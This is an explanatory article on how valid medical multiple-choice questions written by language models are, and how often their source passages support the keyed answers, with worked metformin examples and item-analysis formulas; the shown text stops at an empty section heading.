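# Medical multiple-choice questions written by language models: whether they are valid and whether their source supports the answers

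## What makes a medical multiple-choice question valid, and how does a language model write one?

Multiple-choice questions are one of the main forms of written test in medical education, used in course quizzes, end-of-year examinations and the licensing examinations students must pass before they can practise. A good question can take up to an hour to write, according to estimates cited in *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* (Reid, French and colleagues, 2025). Large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text how to produce new text, can draft a set of questions in minutes, and both teachers and students now use them for this. A question written this way can look finished but measure something other than the knowledge it seems to measure, or have a wrong answer marked as correct.

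### The parts of an item

Test developers call one question, with everything that belongs to it, an item. NBME (2021), the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States, which helps to develop the country's medical licensing examination, illustrates the usual format in its *Item-Writing Guide* with a case that runs roughly as follows:

> A 32-year-old man has grown steadily weaker in his arms and legs over four days. Ten days ago he had an infection of the upper airways. His temperature is 37.8 °C and he is taking 42 shallow breaths a minute. Both sides of his face are weak, and so are all four limbs, equally on left and right. Sensation is normal. The doctor cannot elicit any tendon reflexes. Which diagnosis is most likely?
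>
> - A. Polymyositis
> - B. Guillain-Barré syndrome
> - C. Acute disseminated encephalomyelitis
> - D. Myasthenia gravis
> - E. Poliomyelitis

The stem is everything before the options, here a short patient case, or vignette, and a closing question, which NBME calls the lead-in. The key is the option marked as correct, here B, and the other four options are distractors. Practice items usually include an explanation. NBME prints none for this item, but one might read: "Guillain-Barré syndrome is an immune attack on the peripheral nerves that often follows an infection, weakens both sides of the body and abolishes the reflexes. Myasthenia gravis and polymyositis usually leave the reflexes intact, and poliomyelitis tends to weaken one side more than the other. Acute disseminated encephalomyelitis affects the brain and spinal cord and usually causes confusion, which this man does not have."

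NBME ranks all five diagnoses on one line by likelihood, with poliomyelitis as the least likely, polymyositis as the second most likely and Guillain-Barré syndrome well ahead of both. The format is called "single best answer" because the key has to be better than the other options, which may be partly right. A key is therefore an error if it is medically wrong or if it is no better than one of the distractors.

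NBME's "cover-the-options" rule is a quick test of the stem: a student who knows the subject should usually be able to name the answer without seeing the options. An item that asks which statement about pseudogout is true, and then offers one option on heredity, one on sex and one on treatment, fails this test because nobody can rank those options on a single scale. Some wording faults make an item harder for reasons unrelated to medicine, such as options so long that the item tests reading speed. Others produce cueing, which lets a test-wise student find the correct answer without knowing the subject.

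An item without flaws can still test less than its writer intended. "A woman has venous thromboembolism; what is the best treatment?" only requires the student to recall a fact. NBME's alternative describes a 47-year-old woman on an oral contraceptive who is short of breath and has a swollen calf the day after a ten-hour flight. The student must work out what is wrong with her before knowing about treatments is useful. A correct answer to the first item is therefore poor evidence that a student can recognise the disease in a patient.

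### Validity belongs to the use of the scores

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the best-known argument that validity is a property of what people take a score to mean and what they do because of it (*Validity of Psychological Assessment*, 1995). Measurement theorists therefore object to the phrases "a valid question" and "a validated test", which teachers often use. Scores on the same forty items might justify telling a student which chapter to reread but not holding that student back a year. Messick names two general threats to validity. A test can be too narrow for the construct, the knowledge or skill it is supposed to measure, as when an examination in general medicine asks only about the heart. Its scores can also reflect something besides the construct, which can happen because of cueing or needlessly long options.

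Evidence that an examination is valid for one purpose does not automatically support using it for another. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an examination that shows whether medical students have reached the minimum needed to pass a paediatrics placement. Evidence that it does this would not justify using it to license paediatric residents.

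Downing's *Validity* (2003) set out five kinds of validity evidence for medical educators: content, response process, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences. Medical authors often call these "Messick's five sources", though Messick lists six aspects of validity, the extra one being whether the meaning of a score generalises. Downing took the five from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The latest edition dates from 2014, and the three bodies made it free to read in 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. In June 2024 they appointed a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024).

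Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the right material in the right proportions. Examiners plan this coverage with a blueprint. NBME's example blueprint for a cardiovascular examination has ten items on ischaemic heart disease, six on hypertension, four on systolic heart failure and two on diastolic heart failure.

Response process means the thinking students do while answering. If an item claims to test diagnostic reasoning, students should get it right by reasoning, not by spotting a familiar phrase. In *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, researchers gave 22 specialists in internal medicine 32 items from US licensing and specialty examinations, then had them think aloud to match each answer to the thoughts behind it. The method also suits practice questions. In *Testing that Makes You Think*, eight medical and eight nursing students thought aloud over a 19-item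 test with two versions, one of which had more plausible distractors. The researchers wanted to know whether these distractors made students think harder about how the options differ.

Internal structure concerns whether students who do well on one item tend to do well on the rest. *Artificial intelligence in radiology examinations* (2025) gave a 15-item radiology test to 115 students at a Turkish medical school and correlated the result on each item with the score on the other items. It did not calculate a reliability coefficient because it had only five items from each of the three writing methods it compared, too few for a stable estimate.

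Relations to other variables are the links between test scores and something outside the test. For example, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* compared doctors' scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) with in-hospital deaths among patients with any of five conditions. Differences between doctors accounted for 5% of the variability in the likelihood of death and differences between hospitals for 12%, so any examination score could predict little of that variability.

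Consequences are what happens to people because of the scores, and a use of scores can be hard to defend even when the items are excellent. For example, US residency programmes have used USMLE results to screen applicants, although *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* points out that the examination was not designed to predict success in residency and that studies disagree on whether it does.

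Few tests have evidence of all five kinds. *Development of a written assessment for a national interprofessional cardiotocography education program* collected all five for a Danish written test on fetal heart monitoring. For items written by language models, the evidence is uneven. Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli (2026), in *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education*, found 71 studies up to February 2026. All 71 reported on content, 40 on relations to other variables, 35 on response process, 31 on internal structure and 25 on consequences. Most relied on experts reading the items rather than students answering them, and most examined GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed.

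Some of that gap is common to research on medical school tests in general. In *A Scoping Review of Assessments in Undergraduate Medical Education*, which covers tests of every origin, 63% of studies examined relations to other variables and 47% examined internal structure. The shares for model-written items are not much lower, at 56% and 44%.

### Practice questions and examinations that decide progress

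Educators distinguish formative tests, which help students learn, from summative tests, which count toward a grade, a promotion or a licence. Because decisions rest on summative scores, NBME says examiners should show that the scores are highly reproducible and that the content matches the conclusions drawn from them. A written examination typically needs 100 or more items to meet this standard. NBME accepts less evidence for low-stakes tests, but still expects some.

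Language models have the most obvious appeal for writing practice questions. Reid and colleagues describe students drawing on an unlimited supply, fitted to gaps in their knowledge and available at any hour. Errors matter at least as much in practice questions as in examinations, because a wrong key can teach students a false fact instead of just losing them marks. Errors are also harder to catch in practice. When a whole class sits an examination, the pattern of answers can reveal a faulty item, and the teacher can drop it before releasing the grades. A student revising alone with a chatbot has only one set of answers and can check the key only against an explanation from the same model that chose it.

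### The arithmetic of item analysis

Four statistics recur in studies of model-written items. Three describe a single item and the fourth a whole test.

The difficulty index, often written *p*, is the proportion of students who answer the item correctly:

*p* = number of correct answers ÷ number of students

If 74 of 100 students choose the key, the item's difficulty index, *p*, is 0.74. Despite the name, a higher value means an easier item. According to NBME, an examiner learns little about the group from items with *p* above 0.95 or below 0.30.

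The upper-lower discrimination index compares strong students with weak ones. The examiner ranks everyone by total score, takes a group from each end (commonly the top and bottom 27%, or a quarter for convenience) and subtracts:

*D* = *p* in the upper group − *p* in the lower group

In one of NBME's worked examples, 90% of the top quarter and 60% of the bottom quarter chose the key, so *D* = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. (NBME prints +0.33 as the "discrimination index" of this item. That is a different statistic; NBME describes its index as a correlation.)

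Another NBME example shows how a key error affects these numbers. Only 2% of students chose option B, which was marked as the key. It was chosen by 1% of the top group and 6% of the bottom group, so *D* = −0.05. Option C was chosen by 91% of the top group and 51% of the bottom group, so the examiner had almost certainly marked the wrong letter. With the key moved to C, *p* rises to 0.76 and *D* to 0.40.

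The upper-lower index ignores everyone in the middle. The corrected point-biserial correlation, also called the item-rest correlation, uses all the students. It correlates success on the item, scored 1 or 0, with the score on the *other* items:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) ÷ *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

*M*₁ is the mean score on the other items among students who got this one right, *M*₀ the same mean among those who got it wrong, and *s* the standard deviation of those scores over the whole group. Take an invented class of four and an eleven-item test:

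| Student | This item | Other ten items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Here *M*₁ = 7, *M*₀ = 5, *s* = 2.24 and *p* = 0.5, so *r* = (2 ÷ 2.24) × 0.5 = 0.45. "Corrected" means that the score leaves out the item. Using the totals in the last column instead would give 0.60, because the item would be partly correlated with itself. This inflates the figure more in shorter tests, and many tests of model-written items are short.

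KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson and the number of the formula in their paper, estimates reliability, meaning how consistently a set of items ranks students:

KR-20 = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *s*²)

*k* is the number of items, Σ*p*(1 − *p*) is the sum of the item variances, and *s*² is now the variance of the total scores. If the items were unrelated, this sum would equal *s*² and KR-20 would be 0. When the same students tend to do well across items, the total scores spread out and KR-20 rises towards 1. Suppose a test has 20 items, each with *p* = 0.6, and the total scores have a variance of 16. The item variances add up to 20 × 0.24 = 4.8, and KR-20 = (20 ÷ 19) × (1 − 4.8 ÷ 16) = 0.74.

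These figures cannot show that a key is medically correct. If the students and the item writer all learned the same outdated rule, an item with a wrong key will still have good statistics.

### Five ways to make a model write items, and where the key comes from

A language model writes a multiple-choice question as it writes any other text, by extending a prompt one fragment at a time. Methods differ in the material on which the answer marked correct is based, and so in what a reviewer can check that answer against.

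The simplest way to get a question from a language model is to give it a topic. Medical students increasingly ask ChatGPT for practice questions without giving it any source text, according to *Prompting the Question*. Examiners write more careful prompts. For the specialty examination in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, the researchers used GPT-4o through its ordinary web page, with memory and file uploads off. They revised a reusable prompt over several rounds until it specified the clinical complexity, the length of the case and the structure of the options. Even with a good prompt, the model's answer key comes from its training. A reviewer has no source document to check it against, so they have to know the answer or look it up.

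A second method is to give the model a source passage, such as a textbook page or a set of lecture notes, and tell it to write from that. The prompt in *ECG-LLM* (2025), a project on electrocardiography, asks for four options, of which the correct one must come from the passage and the other three are made up by the model. If the model follows the prompt, the passage supports the key, but it need not cover the distractors, and one of them could be just as correct as the key. The prompt separately requires a question that students can answer without further context. In the Turkish radiology study, the researchers gave GPT-4o the lecturers' own slides and notes in August 2024 and took the first five questions from each conversation unedited.

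The text given to a model does not always contain the answer to the question it writes. In *MCQG-SRefine* (2024), the model receives a patient case, a topic and a point to test. It drafts a USMLE-style question, criticises the draft and corrects it. The case can supply all the facts in the stem but leave the model to provide the medical rule that makes one option best. The correct answer then depends partly on the case and partly on the model's training, and a reader cannot easily separate the two.

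Retrieval-augmented generation replaces the hand-picked passage with a search. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes such a system, built to answer questions rather than write them. The researchers cut 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents into overlapping chunks of at most 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A second program turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The system then looked up relevant chunks for each question and added them to the prompt. To write questions, a teacher would search with a topic or learning objective instead.

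The key should then come from the fetched chunks, and Reid and colleagues argue that this substantially lowers the risk of invented facts. However, the search can introduce errors of its own. The cardiology collection spans guidelines from 2012 to 2024, so a search can return a recommendation that a later edition has withdrawn, and the resulting key would match its passage but be wrong. The method is still uncommon in related work on teaching cases, where the scoping review *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* found that most studies used fairly simple prompts.

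Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Fine-tuning on past examination items teaches the model their format, length and typical distractors. *Training Optimus Prime, M.D* (2019), which predates ChatGPT, describes fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to draft items for medical certification. Unless the prompt includes a source passage, the key still comes from the model's training, which now includes the answers to the past items, even any that are out of date.

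The last method, template-based item generation, is older than language models and doesn't require them. *A suggestive approach for assessing item quality, usability and validity* describes it as a three-stage process that begins with a cognitive model, a structured account of the information a clinician would use to solve the problem. In the radiology study, the researchers chose five joint diseases and listed the plausible ages, sexes, symptoms, histories and X-ray findings for each. They also wrote two question templates with gaps. A program picked one disease at random as the correct answer, drew the distractors from the others and filled the gaps, producing 322 items. The answer key comes from a table that experts wrote, and a reviewer can trace each answer to an entry in it.

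The drawback is the work of writing the table. *Using a Hybrid of AI and Template-Based Method in Automatic Item Generation* (Kıyak and Kononowicz, 2025) proposed having a language model write it and the older kind of program fill in the template. The key then depends on a model's output again, but an expert can check that output once for a whole family of items. Any mistake the expert misses will appear in every item that uses the same entry.

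## What does it mean for a question to be answerable from its context?

A model that writes an item from a textbook page has the page in its prompt, but the student who answers the item usually sees only the stem and options. "Answerable from its context" can therefore mean that the passage given to the model contains the answer, or that the stem gives the student enough facts to work it out, and an item can meet one condition without meeting the other.

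### The passage and the stem

In school reading tests, pupils answer from the same text that the model used to write the questions. In *From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025), models wrote questions about stories for Portuguese primary school pupils. In one story a little pink elephant sees a white flower wilting, and the question is how the elephant felt. The pupil can find the answer, "distressed", in the story.

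Most medical tests do not show students the source passage. The stem gives the facts about the patient, and the student has to recall the medical rule. For example, a stem about a drug that is dangerous in kidney failure needs to give the patient's kidney function, but it should not give the level at which doctors stop the drug if the item is meant to test that.

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test for medical AI models made from case reports published in 2025, built this separation into its checks. The researchers used o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write, criticise and finally judge the questions. The judge had to check each question twice. It first compared the question and answer key with the case report. Then it had to disregard the report and look for a clear path to a single answer, using only what an examinee would see: the opening scenario, the questions, the images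 without their captions and the answers to earlier questions on the same patient. Physicians then repeated both checks. The second check is probably hard for people too, because a reviewer who has just read the report can fill in a missing laboratory value without noticing.

Items can also lose part of their context when someone copies them. For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of tests for medical language models, a practising physician reviewed samples from four widely used question sets. Some items were unanswerable because a necessary photograph or electrocardiogram was missing. One referred to "the summary above", but there was no summary. Developers try to prevent this with instructions. *SpineBench* (2025) has a model write open-ended questions from textbook pages, and its prompt requires each question to be complete without other questions or outside materials.

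### Four conditions

Researchers use "answerable" for several different things. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, count wrong keys, multiple correct options, ambiguity, missing context and bad grammar among the errors that make a question unanswerable. Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, had medical experts check questions and answers that a model had written from textbook paragraphs. Their "answerability" is the share of items on which no expert raised a flag of any kind. A single figure like this hides which faults the items have, and the faults need different repairs. It is more useful to ask about four conditions separately:

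1. The passage supports the key: the key follows from the source passage, given the facts in the stem.
2. The stem is sufficient: it contains every fact about the patient that a knowledgeable student needs to choose the best option without seeing the passage.
3. No distractor is equally defensible: once all those facts are known, no other option is as good as the key.
4. The item requires the knowledge it is meant to test: no cueing gives away the key.

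An insufficient stem can be hard to tell apart from an equally defensible distractor, because both make a good student hesitate between two options. The fix usually shows which fault the question has. The stem was insufficient if adding a fact the writer had in mind leaves only one correct answer, and the distractor was at fault if the writer has to change an option.

A stem that includes everything needed to answer the question can also give away too much. In their prompt for writing questions, Wang and colleagues tell the model not to describe what an image shows, because the questions are supposed to test whether the examinee can interpret it. Adding "the X-ray shows a fracture" to the stem would let an examinee answer without the X-ray, but the question would no longer test whether they can read one.

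### A worked example: metformin and the kidneys

Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. It leaves the body through the kidneys, so it can accumulate when they work poorly. This raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), measured in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface. A lower eGFR means worse function.

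Suppose a teacher gives a model the following page of lecture notes. The page is invented, but its rules match a current US drug label, A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026).

> Measure eGFR before starting metformin and at least once a year afterwards. Do not use metformin if eGFR is below 30. Starting it is not recommended if eGFR is between 30 and 45. If eGFR falls below 45 in a patient who already takes it, weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. If eGFR falls below 30, stop it.
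>
> Case: A 67-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has taken metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day, for nine years. She feels well. Her eGFR was 52 a year ago. It is now 26, and a repeat test gives the same result.

A sound item from these notes would be:

> A 67-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has taken metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day, for nine years. She feels well. Her eGFR was 52 a year ago. It is now 26, and a repeat test gives the same result. What is the most appropriate change to her metformin?
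>
> - A. No change
> - B. Halve the dose
> - C. Switch to slow-release tablets at the same daily dose
> - D. Stop it

The key is D, which the notes support. The stem gives the patient's eGFR, and the other options all leave her on metformin, which she should no longer take. A student has to know that an eGFR of 26 is too low for metformin. D is also correct in Europe, where the medicines regulator rules out the drug below 30 (EMA's *Metformin and metformin-containing medicines* (2016)).

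**The stem omits the kidney value.** The model leaves out both eGFR results and keeps everything else, including the key:

> A 67-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has taken metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day, for nine years. She feels well. What is the most appropriate change to her metformin?

A reviewer who compares this question with the notes will find the same woman there, with an eGFR of 26 and a rule to stop the drug, so the passage still supports the key. The student cannot know any of this, and if the woman's eGFR were 80, the best answer would be A.

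**The key contradicts the passage.** The stem and options are the same as in the sound item, but the model marks B, halving the dose, as the key. At an eGFR of 26, this contradicts the notes and is poor medical practice, though it sounds like a cautious response to failing kidneys and would be reasonable in Europe at an eGFR of 38. A student who knows the subject will choose D and be marked wrong.

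**The key is good medicine but absent from the passage.** The model writes about another effect of the same drug:

> A 67-year-old woman has taken metformin for nine years. Her eGFR is 72. She has numb feet and anaemia with enlarged red blood cells. Which blood test is most likely to show the cause?
>
> - A. Ferritin
> - B. HbA1c
> - C. Lactate
> - D. Vitamin B12

The key, D, is correct. Metformin can lower vitamin B12, and the US label recommends measuring it every two to three years. The lecture notes contain nothing about vitamins, so the model must have taken the answer from its training. If the teacher had supplied the whole label instead of a page about kidneys, the passage would have supported the key much better.

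**A distractor is also correct.** Here the model asks for a reason to stop the drug:

> A 67-year-old woman takes metformin for type 2 diabetes. Her eGFR is 52. Which of these developments would mean that she must stop taking it?
>
> - A. A fall in eGFR to 48
> - B. A fall in eGFR to 26
> - C. Diabetic ketoacidosis
> - D. Mild nausea

The model marks B as correct, and the notes support it. But the label also lists diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones, as a contraindication, so C is equally correct. Someone who checks the item only against the notes will miss the problem, because the notes do not cover ketoacidosis. Adding facts about the woman would not fix the item, so the writer has to replace C.

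None of these four versions gives the answer away. The sound item would if the model added "which is too low for metformin to be safe" after "It is now 26". A student who had never heard of eGFR could then choose D.

| Version | Passage supports key | Stem is sufficient | No equally defensible distractor | Requires the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney value missing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
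| Key contradicts the notes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vitamin B12 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ketoacidosis as a distractor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer given away | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition is therefore the only one to fail in at least one version. When the key contradicts the notes, two conditions fail, because the notes support another option and that option is better than the one the model marked as correct.

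### Why a supported key can still be wrong

Whether a passage supports a key depends only on the passage and the item, so an out-of-date passage can support a key that is no longer medically true. Until 2016, US labels ruled out metformin based on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. *Should Metformin Use In Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease Be Expanded?* lists the limits as 1.5 mg/dL for men and 1.4 for women. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) then reviewed the evidence, concluded that many patients with moderately reduced kidney function could take the drug safely, and required manufacturers to switch to estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR).

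For a 50-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, a textbook chapter from 2014 would support the key "Metformin is contraindicated because of his kidney function." The standard formula now in use (CKD-EPI 2021) puts his eGFR at about 52, and the current label allows starting metformin at that level. The key is therefore now a key error, even though it still follows from the chapter. A model working from the same chapter might instead give the current answer, which it learned in training, and that key would be correct even though it contradicts the chapter. A reviewer who rejected every unsupported key would reject the correct item and keep the wrong one.

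The 2015 guideline for England recommended metformin alone as the first treatment for most adults with type 2 diabetes, according to TM Magazine. Since February 2026, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has recommended slow-release metformin together with an SGLT-2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine, even for people with no other relevant illness (NICE's *Initial medicines* (2026)). A teacher who generated practice questions from the old guideline in 2025 may now have questions whose marked answers are supported by that guideline but are wrong under the new one.

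Two current sources can also disagree. Suppose a newly diagnosed patient has an eGFR of 38 and has never taken metformin. The US label advises against starting it. European product information for one brand, reproduced by Farmacja Praktyczna (2022), allows up to 1,000 mg a day at this level, with a starting dose of at most half that. The European regulator reasoned that a lower dose and closer monitoring sufficiently reduce the risk of lactic acidosis (EMA). In the UK, the 2026 guideline, as summarised by Diabetes on the Net, limits the dose to 1 g a day below an eGFR of 45 and rules out new prescriptions below 30. "Do not start metformin" would therefore be a good key under the US label but not under the UK guideline. Sources can conflict even within one region. According to EMA, before the 2016 review product information varied between EU countries and no longer matched clinical guidelines.

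An item writer can sometimes settle such a conflict by naming the authority in the question, as in "According to the current US label, ...". The key is then correct wherever the student lives, though the item tests knowledge of a particular document. For students who will practise under other rules, changing the passage would be better.

A passage may also be wrong. If a lecturer types "below 50" instead of "below 30" on a slide, a model that follows the slide will reproduce the mistake. Published question sets also contain errors. Medical students screening items for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed one that asked which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, because the marked answer contradicted established knowledge. Case reports describe what doctors did for one patient, which is not always what they should do for the next, so the marked answer can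 match the report and still not be the best treatment.

Support and truth are also easy to confuse in studies of "hallucination", the usual word for false or invented output from a language model. Colelough and colleagues set out to count any content that the source paragraph did not support, but their formal definition also covers false, inaccurate and irrelevant content and failures to follow instructions. Their headline rate of 19.7%, for the open model LLaMA-70B-Instruct, therefore does not measure unsupported answers alone or false answers alone.

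### When an unsupported but true key matters

The vitamin B12 item shows why the purpose of a test matters. Suppose the teacher assigned the page on metformin and the kidneys and wants to know who studied it. A student who learned the page thoroughly may get the item wrong, while another who never opened it may get it right after seeing vitamin B12 deficiency on a hospital ward. The item is medically sound, but it is poor evidence of who did the reading, and marking students down for missing it would be unfair.

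Students can still answer a question from prior knowledge when it keeps to the passage. Balepur and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which scores on multiple-choice questions about a passage correlated with what readers already knew about its subject. A student who learned the rules on metformin last year can answer the sound item without opening the notes. The teacher can be fairly confident that the item covers the assigned material, but less confident that a correct answer came from reading it.

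Support from the source matters most when the question is about the text itself. If students are given a clinical trial's abstract and asked what the trial found, the right answer is whatever the abstract reports, even if later trials found the opposite. An answer key based on those later trials would be wrong for this question, even though it would describe the drug accurately.

An unsupported key is less serious in a test of general clinical knowledge. Doctors should know about metformin and vitamin B12, and a teacher might be glad to have the item. Additions to a source can also be harmless in other teaching materials. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, investigators questioned a language model that was working from scripted teaching cases. The model supplied content that was not in the script in 79 of 547 answers (14.4%), and the investigators judged none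 of it to be inappropriate fabrication. This is limited evidence about answer keys, because a key that states a medical rule has to be true, while an invented detail about a fictional patient only has to be plausible.

Someone therefore has to check an unsupported key against another source. For the B12 item, a teacher could look up the drug label, confirm the link and file the label with the item in place of the lecture notes. This takes a few minutes if they know where to look. A student practising alone may not realise that the key came from outside the notes, and so may not check it.

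## How often does the source passage fail to support the keyed answer?

Few researchers have measured this directly. That requires reading each item beside its source passage, and most studies of medical items ask reviewers to judge the item on its own. In the largest medical count, reviewers found a fault in about one in five question-answer pairs and raised about 32 flags per 100 multiple-choice items. The model that wrote those items is now about two years old, and some of the flags may not be about whether the passage supports the answer.

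### A count from medical textbooks

Colelough and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine built ClinIQLink, a collection of questions, from public-domain medical textbooks. A program removed navigation text and disclaimers, dropped very short paragraphs, and kept coherent ones that named enough specific things. LLaMA-70B-Instruct then wrote one question and answer from each paragraph. The researchers measured the running costs of Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, so that was apparently the version they used.

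The program chose one of seven formats to suit the paragraph: true/false, multiple choice, list, short answer, "multi-hop" (which takes several steps of reasoning), and inverse versions of short answer and multi-hop. An inverse question reverses the logic, for instance by asking which drug is *not* safe. The program later added stronger distractors to some multiple-choice and list questions. The result was 5,543 question-answer pairs.

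Medically trained annotators saw each pair with its source paragraph and scored the pair's relevance to general practice from 1 to 5. They could also raise a dispute flag for a factual error or a separate feedback flag. A second annotator, who did not know the first one's verdict, checked about 45% of the pairs, and two adjudicators settled conflicts.

Of the 5,543 pairs, 1,090 (19.7%, 95% confidence interval 18.6% to 20.7%) met the researchers' definition of a hallucination. All but 67 pairs (98.8%) got the top relevance score, including at least 1,023 of the 1,090 faulty ones. The researchers call this score "plausibility" and conclude that faulty answers almost always look plausible. That slightly overstates the result, because the annotators scored relevance, not how convincing an answer was. But a teacher who discarded only the questions that looked off-topic would have kept nearly all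 the faulty ones.

The flags were very unevenly spread across the formats:

| Format | Items | Feedback flags | Disputes | Flags per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 897 | 54 | 53 | 12 |
| Multiple choice | 904 | 181 | 108 | 32 |
| List | 855 | 144 | 223 | 43 |
| Short answer | 448 | 44 | 15 | 13 |
| Short answer, inverse | 813 | 94 | 13 | 13 |
| Multi-hop | 814 | 57 | 34 | 11 |
| Multi-hop, inverse | 812 | 67 | 15 | 10 |

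A May 2026 revision of the paper has the same counts. An item could have more than one flag, so 32 flags per 100 items may mean that fewer than 32% of items were flagged. Few items probably had more than one, since there were 1,102 flags and 1,090 faulty pairs, but the researchers do not explain how they got from one number to the other.

The meaning of a feedback flag is less clear. The researchers describe it in their methods as a mark for "more obvious hallucinations", but under their table as "comment-only feedback", which could include a remark about wording. Disputes alone come to 12 per 100 multiple-choice items and 6 per 100 true/false items. So the annotators found a fault in roughly 12% to 32% of the multiple-choice items, depending on what the feedback flags were for.

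It is also unclear how closely two annotators would agree about a multiple-choice item. The researchers report high agreement on whether answers were valid (a weighted kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that figure excludes multiple-choice and list items, the two formats with the most flags.

The options are a likely reason multiple choice did so much worse than short answers. A short answer makes one claim to check against the paragraph, while a multiple-choice item also implies that every distractor is wrong. Lists have a similar weakness, because leaving out one entry is enough to make the answer wrong. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the program matched formats to paragraphs, and the paragraphs that suited multiple choice may have been harder to write about.

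### Why a flag is not always an unsupported key

This study counts an answer as a hallucination if it is either false or unsupported, so its hallucination count could be higher or lower than the number of unsupported keys. If the model repeats an outdated paragraph, an annotator should dispute the answer as false, and the pair counts as a hallucination even though the paragraph supports it. If the answer is true but absent from the paragraph, an annotator looking for factual errors could easily accept it.

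Colelough and colleagues justify their definition by saying that medical researchers have not agreed on a narrower one. The definition suits their purpose, because anyone building a test for AI models wants to remove bad questions, whatever is wrong with them. A teacher can use the 19.7% to estimate roughly how many of that model's drafts needed an expert's attention, but not to judge reliably how often the model departed from the source passage.

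Such counts depend heavily on the standard used. Colelough and colleagues cite an earlier project, RealMedQA, in which clinicians accepted only 19% of 1,200 question-answer pairs. The clinicians also judged whether the question was plausible and whether the answer dealt with it effectively, so their 81% rejection rate and the 19.7% measure different things.

### A closer measure from school reading tests

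Leite and colleagues measured this more directly, though outside medicine, in a study of Portuguese primary school pupils. They compared questions about 12 stories from four sources, with 45 items from each: human authors, the October 2024 version of GPT-4o, Google's open model Gemma-2-27B, and a two-step method. In the last, a small model trained on questions about fairy tales wrote the question, and Gemma-2 then wrote the key and the distractors.

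Eighteen teachers and educational publishing staff reviewed the items in late 2024. Three reviewed each item, and the majority decided. They did not know who or what had written an item or which option was the key. They judged whether the story contained an answer to the question, then either chose the matching option or reported that no option matched. This is a better test than showing reviewers the key and asking if they object, because people tend to go along with an answer already marked correct.

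| Writer | Items judged | Answerable | Answer not in the text | Answer in the text but not in the options | Several valid answers | Key differs from reviewers' choice | More than one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 33 (86.8%) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2 | 35 | 33 (94.3%) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-step method | 37 | 25 (67.6%) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

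The human authors, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 each had 33 of their original 45 items (73%) pass every stage. Both large models have higher percentages than the human authors here because these percentages leave out items the reviewers had already rejected for badly formed questions or unclear options, and the reviewers rejected more of the models' items than of the human ones.

Some of the discarded items also lacked support in the source passage. One generated question asked why the mother got angry with her eldest daughter, but the mother in the story was never truly angry. The reviewers recorded this as a fault in the question's meaning, so the table does not include it.

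For both human authors and GPT-4o, the usual problem was that the story contained an answer but none of the options quite matched it. One reviewer complained that the correct option was "not completely in line" with the text. In this small sample, people made this mistake about as often as GPT-4o did. ClinIQLink has no human-written questions, so we can't tell whether a doctor writing from the same paragraphs would have done better than 19.7%.

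The two-step method was clearly worse. Leite and colleagues attribute this to dividing the work between two models. The first can write a question without specifying an answer, and the second must then produce a "correct" option even if the story has none. It would be safer to choose a fact from the passage as the keyed answer before writing the question.

These rates should not be applied to medicine, where an item often involves an invented patient and requires the student to apply a rule, which leaves more room for error. But the procedure would work quite well there. A medical reviewer could read the passage and the item with the key hidden, choose an answer, and note which sentence supports it.

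### How a key loses its support

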